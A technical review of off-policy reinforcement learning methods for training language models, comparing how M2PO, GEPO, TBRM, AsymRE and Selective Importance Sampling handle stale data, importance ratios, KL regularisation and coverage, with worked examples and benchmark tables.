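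### Why the papers disagree about M2PO and GEPO

M2PO was stable in its inventors' experiments with data 256 updates old. But when Huang and colleagues ran it with the recommended threshold of 0.04, training collapsed at a maximum lag of only 12, and reducing the lag to 10 didn't reliably prevent this. The share of tokens that M2PO kept became erratic and at times approached zero. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues found that M2PO's accuracy peaked early and then declined, though it still beat the other existing methods on the Qwen model.

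The reported lags describe different kinds of data.

| Experiments | Age of the data, in updates | How the age varies |
|---|---|---|
| M2PO | 256 to 259 | Nearly constant |
| VESPO | 0 to N − 1, with N up to 64 | The same for all data in one update |
| TETPO | 1 to 32 | Random for each response |
| VCPO | Up to 2, 10, 12 or 128 | Mixed, sometimes within one response |
| GEPO | Up to 64 | Depends on simulated network delays |

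Huang and colleagues suspect that mixing data of different ages was responsible, because it widens the distribution of ratios. A batch-wide average would then lead M2PO to mask mainly the older tokens. Results from Tian and colleagues fit this explanation. They ran M2PO with 1,024 updates on each set of responses, so all the data in any one update had the same age. M2PO reached competitive accuracy, although their own method needed about a third less time.

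Mixed ages can't fully explain why M2PO masked nearly everything. It never masks tokens with ratios between 0.82 and 1.22, so nearly all the tokens it checks must already have been outside that range. The policies had therefore diverged far before the mask removed most of the data. Losing that data may have made the collapse worse, but something else must have started it. Huang and colleagues ran this test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on GPUs prone to training-inference mismatch, which may have contributed.

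The results for GEPO conflict in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues reported that GEPO kept most of its gains with data up to 64 updates old. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues saw its accuracy drop sharply around steps 200 and 450, with data at most 32 updates old. One likely reason is that the second group left out the KL penalty. In GEPO's own experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, just weakening that penalty caused a large drop in accuracy.

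The two groups may also have tested different algorithms. In Zhang and colleagues' published equations and code, GEPO's denominator is a group average of the sampling policy's probabilities, but Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe it as a group average of the learning policy's probabilities. With that denominator, the weight wouldn't depend on the sampling policy, so it couldn't correct for the difference between the two policies. If they implemented this version, its collapse in their runs is weak evidence about the original method.

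## Training on old data without importance ratios

VCPO and similar methods keep the importance ratio and control its variance. A trainer can also drop the ratio and give every old response a weight of 1. This removes the variance and saves computation, because the trainer doesn't have to recompute the old policy's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cut training time by about 18 per cent with LGPO, which uses neither the ratio nor the clip and instead skips responses made of very likely tokens. They also found that GRPO stayed stable without the ratio as long as it kept the clip, but the data in that test were at most one update old. On much older data, the unweighted gradient can point the wrong way, so something else has to replace the ratio.

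### Two ways to keep the best policy stationary

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, work out what can replace it. They consider updates in which each response y from the sampling policy contributes

ω(y) · (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y)

Here ω is any weight on the whole response, the baseline b depends only on the prompt, and the reward R may include a KL penalty. They ask whether the best policy, π*, is a stationary point, meaning that the expected update is zero once training reaches it.

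According to their Proposition 1, an update can pass this test in only two ways. The weight at π* can be proportional to the sequence ratio π*(y)/μ(y), which brings back the exponential variance. Or the update can use KL regularisation with a baseline equal to the optimal soft value, the highest average regularised reward that any policy can reach on the prompt.

The proof is short if each response has its own adjustable score. Let M(y) = μ(y) · ω(y) · (R(y) − b). The expected update to the score of y is M(y) − π(y) · ΣM, so at a stationary π*,

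M(y) = π*(y) · ΣM

Either M is proportional to π*, which requires the sequence ratio, or M is zero for every response. With equal weights, M is zero for every response only if every advantage is zero. With ordinary rewards, that happens only when all responses earn the same reward.

Failing this test doesn't always ruin training. Suppose the sampling policy gives a correct and a wrong answer equally often, and the baseline is the mean reward. The unweighted update keeps raising the correct answer's score forever, so the model approaches the best policy. Now suppose three answers earn 1, 0.8 and 0, and the sampling policy gives them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean reward is 0.58, and M is 0.04, 0.13 and −0.17. The second-best answer's score rises fastest because that answer was common in the data, so the model ends up always giving it.

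### Why the regularised advantage vanishes

KL regularisation replaces the reward with

R_β(y) = R(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

where π_ref is a fixed reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Putting this policy into the formula gives every response the same regularised reward, the optimal soft value:

V* = β log Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

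In a two-answer example with β = 0.72, the higher reward of the correct answer exactly offsets its higher penalty.

| Answer | Reward | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π* | Penalty | Regularised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.66 | 0.66 |

Any mixture of A and B has a mean regularised reward of 0.66. If the baseline is that mean, both advantages are zero no matter how old the data are. If training overshoots and gives A a probability of 0.9, the regularised rewards become 0.58 for A and 1.16 for B, so the next update favours B.

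This works only if the penalty is part of the reward. If the trainer subtracts the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) separately, the reward and penalty terms in the example no longer cancel at π*. With equal numbers of A and B in the data, the reward term raises A's score by 0.25, but the penalty lowers it by only 0.16.

When β is small, the update is close to an ordinary unweighted policy gradient for much of a run, and the policy is still far from the optimum the theorem describes. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.002 in experiments with a closely related method. At that value, a failed response's regularised reward rises by only 0.1 even if its log-probability has fallen by 50.

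Cao and colleagues also assume that each action fully determines the next state. This is true of plain text generation but not of a model that uses a search engine with unpredictable results. After a lucky result, every continuation has a positive advantage, even under the best policy. The update then trains the model to imitate whatever the sampling policy wrote next. Sequence ratios don't have this problem, because the probabilities of the search results are the same under both policies and cancel.

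### The group-mean update and the Bellman residual

Using the group's mean regularised reward as the baseline gives the update

E_μ[ (R_β(y) − mean of R_β) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Cao and colleagues show that this update performs gradient descent on the variance of R_β across the sampled responses to each prompt. Only the term −β log π(y) in R_β depends on the model's weights, so differentiating the variance gives −2β times the update. Training therefore pushes the responses' penalized rewards toward the same value. GRPO resembles this update, but it adds token ratios, divides by the group's standard deviation and usually applies the KL penalty separately, so the proof doesn't carry over.

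The same update also connects to value-based reinforcement learning, which learns how much reward to expect after each action. The Bellman equation says that the value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and the residual is the difference between the two sides. Yuan and colleagues treat the model's logits as action values and add up the residuals over the whole response. Most terms cancel, leaving V(x) − R_β(y), where V(x) is the model's own value estimate for the prompt. Their algorithm, TBRM, minimises the average square of this difference, which for one prompt is

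variance of R_β + (mean of R_β − V(x))²

If the model can adjust V(x) freely without changing its policy, the second term can always reach zero, so the two objectives have the same best policies. In practice, TBRM can learn from one response per prompt because V(x) comes from the model, whereas the group-mean update needs at least two.

### Why poor coverage still hurts

Neither method can learn about responses that are missing from the data. Suppose a third answer, C, is wrong and never appears in the data, and the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With β = 0.72, the variance is zero whenever A is four times as likely as B. A policy with probabilities of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20 meets that condition, but so does one with 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. The data can't rule out the second policy, which is right only 8 per cent of the time.

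Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the group-mean update therefore requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the data must cover what every policy under consideration might write. With n prompts, the learned policy's shortfall in regularised reward is at most on the order of

(H + B) · √( (1 + C) · log(|Π|/ζ) / n )

where H is the response length, B limits the size of the KL penalty, |Π| is the number of policies considered and ζ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage constant C is the largest value, over all these policies, of

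Σ_t χ²( d_t^π ‖ d_t^μ )

Here d_t is the distribution of states and actions at step t.

Yuan and colleagues present a similar guarantee as a way to avoid the exponential variance of sequence ratios, because it compares states instead of whole trajectories. But for text, a state is the entire prefix, so each term in the sum is the variance of a prefix ratio, and the last term is the variance of the full sequence ratio. In the earlier 8,000-token example, the sum is about 3 million for a single learning policy, so the bound would require about 3 million times as many prompts as it would with perfect coverage.

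Dropping the ratio removes noise from the update but adds no information about responses that the old policy rarely produced. It also means that there are no extreme weights to indicate poor coverage. Researchers can still calculate the ratios' effective sample size as a diagnostic, even if the update doesn't use the ratios.

### Lowering the baseline

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) introduces AsymRE, which gives old responses equal weights. It sets the baseline slightly below the group's mean reward, so successes count for more and failures for less. If half the responses earn 1 and half earn −1, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the advantages from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.9.

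Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ · E_μ[∇ log π] to the update. On fresh data, this term averages to zero. On old data, it equals −δ times the gradient of KL(μ‖π), so lowering the baseline penalises moving away from the sampling policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes the added term as regularisation that makes the model imitate an older policy's responses.

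In the example with the missing answer C, the added term favours the policy that gives A and B more probability, so the model treats unseen answers as bad, which Cao and colleagues call pessimism. They show that, with KL regularisation and some further conditions, AsymRE is equivalent to maximising reward against an opponent that picks the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

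Their guarantee for this version requires only single-policy coverage, meaning that if the data cover one good policy, the learned policy does nearly as well as that one. The coverage sum still appears in the bound, so the guarantee still doesn't extend to the 8,000-token example. The theorem also assumes a much smaller shift than Arnal and colleagues tested. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, it sets δ at about 0.004.

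Arnal and colleagues' own analysis has no KL term. They prove that if every response has its own score and the baseline V is below the sampling policy's mean reward V_μ, training converges to

π(y) = max( 0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ ) / (V_μ − V)

where τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the sampling policy gives two different correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong one with probability 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.5. The table shows where training ends up.

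| Baseline | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the mean) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

When the baseline equals the mean reward, the policy keeps only the most common correct answer. That would be fine for a single problem, but Arnal and colleagues argue that a language model needs to stay diverse to handle many prompts. A baseline far below the mean slows learning.

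In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths problems with the sampling policy refreshed only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 were more stable. Lowering the baseline works like a trust region, so this result fits the earlier evidence that limiting policy movement can prevent collapse without importance ratios.

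*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related danger of leaving out the sampling policy. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so successes and failures should contribute about equally to the loss. Without the sampling policy as a common reference, their contributions also depend on their current log-probabilities. Failures can then dominate the loss if they have become much less likely than successes. A full sequence ratio would instead shrink towards zero for these unlikely failures.

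### Turning off-policy tokens into on-policy ones

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps some ratios and sets the rest to 1. Its method, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), is based on rejection sampling, which discards some samples from one distribution so that the remainder follow another. At each position, let r be the sampled token's ratio and m the largest ratio of any token in the vocabulary. SIS accepts the token with probability r/m and gives it a weight of 1, while a rejected token keeps its ratio r.

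Accepted tokens follow the learning policy's distribution for the given prefix, but setting their weights to 1 can still change the token-level gradient, as the earlier example with two equally common answers shows. Li and colleagues incorrectly conclude that the gradient stays the same.

| Answer | Ratio | Chance of acceptance | Average SIS weight | Contribution with ordinary ratio | Contribution with SIS |
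|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.275 |

The error comes from the rejected tokens. The test has removed most of the high-ratio tokens from that group, so the group no longer follows the sampling policy, and the ordinary ratio is the wrong weight for it. Averaging over only the accepted tokens would correctly give A 80 per cent of the total.

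SIS therefore randomly shrinks ratios towards 1. The token with the largest ratio at a position always gets a weight of 1. To save computation, SIS tests only the sampling policy's ten most likely tokens at each position. Less likely tokens keep their ratios, which are often the most extreme, so SIS still benefits from clipping.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between token-level and sequence-level gradients. The bound grows with the sum of |log r| over the response, and they argue that SIS tightens it by setting many of those terms to zero. By the same argument, setting every weight to 1 would eliminate the gap, but it would leave the mismatch between the old and current policies uncorrected.

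The experiments are more convincing than the theory. On four maths benchmarks, SIS raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.1 to 52.6 per cent with GRPO and from 51.2 to 55.1 per cent with DAPO. CISPO, which caps the token ratio, reached 54.4 per cent, only 0.7 points below the best SIS result. When the trainer made up to 16 updates per batch, accuracy fell with and without SIS but remained higher with it. In a mixture-of-experts model, SIS reduced the instability caused by training-inference mismatch, and combining it with routing replay worked best.

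### Results against ratio-based methods

The table compares the average percentage accuracy of methods with and without ratios on maths benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Data | Without ratios | With ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 1.5B model | Fresh | TBRM: 35.3 | GRPO: 34.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 7B model | Fresh | TBRM: 45.4 | GRPO: 44.1 |
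| Zhang and colleagues, 3B model | Reused batches | LGPO: 26.0 | GRPO: 25.5 |
| Li and colleagues, 8B model | Reused batches | All weights 1: 47.3 | Unclipped token ratios: 48.1 |

TBRM can compete with GRPO, but Yuan and colleagues generated new responses for every update, so they didn't test how well it tolerates old data. In the third row, Zhang and colleagues made four updates per batch, so the data were at most three updates old, and LGPO led by only half a point. Arnal and colleagues found that, on much older data, AsymRE learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though they call for more testing. In the last row, dropping the ratio without replacing it lowered accuracy slightly.

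*Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tests another Bellman method, ReVal, which reuses past responses from a replay buffer. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ReVal improved on GRPO by 2.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 4.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. ReVal both uses a new objective and reuses more data, so the comparison doesn't show how a ratio-based method would do with the same buffer.

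GRPO is also a weak baseline on old data, where M2PO, TETPO and VESPO have all outperformed it. None of these experiments compares the KL-regularised group-mean update with those three methods on equally old data. Arnal and colleagues' runs also don't test Cao and colleagues' version of AsymRE, because the runs omit the KL term that its guarantee depends on.
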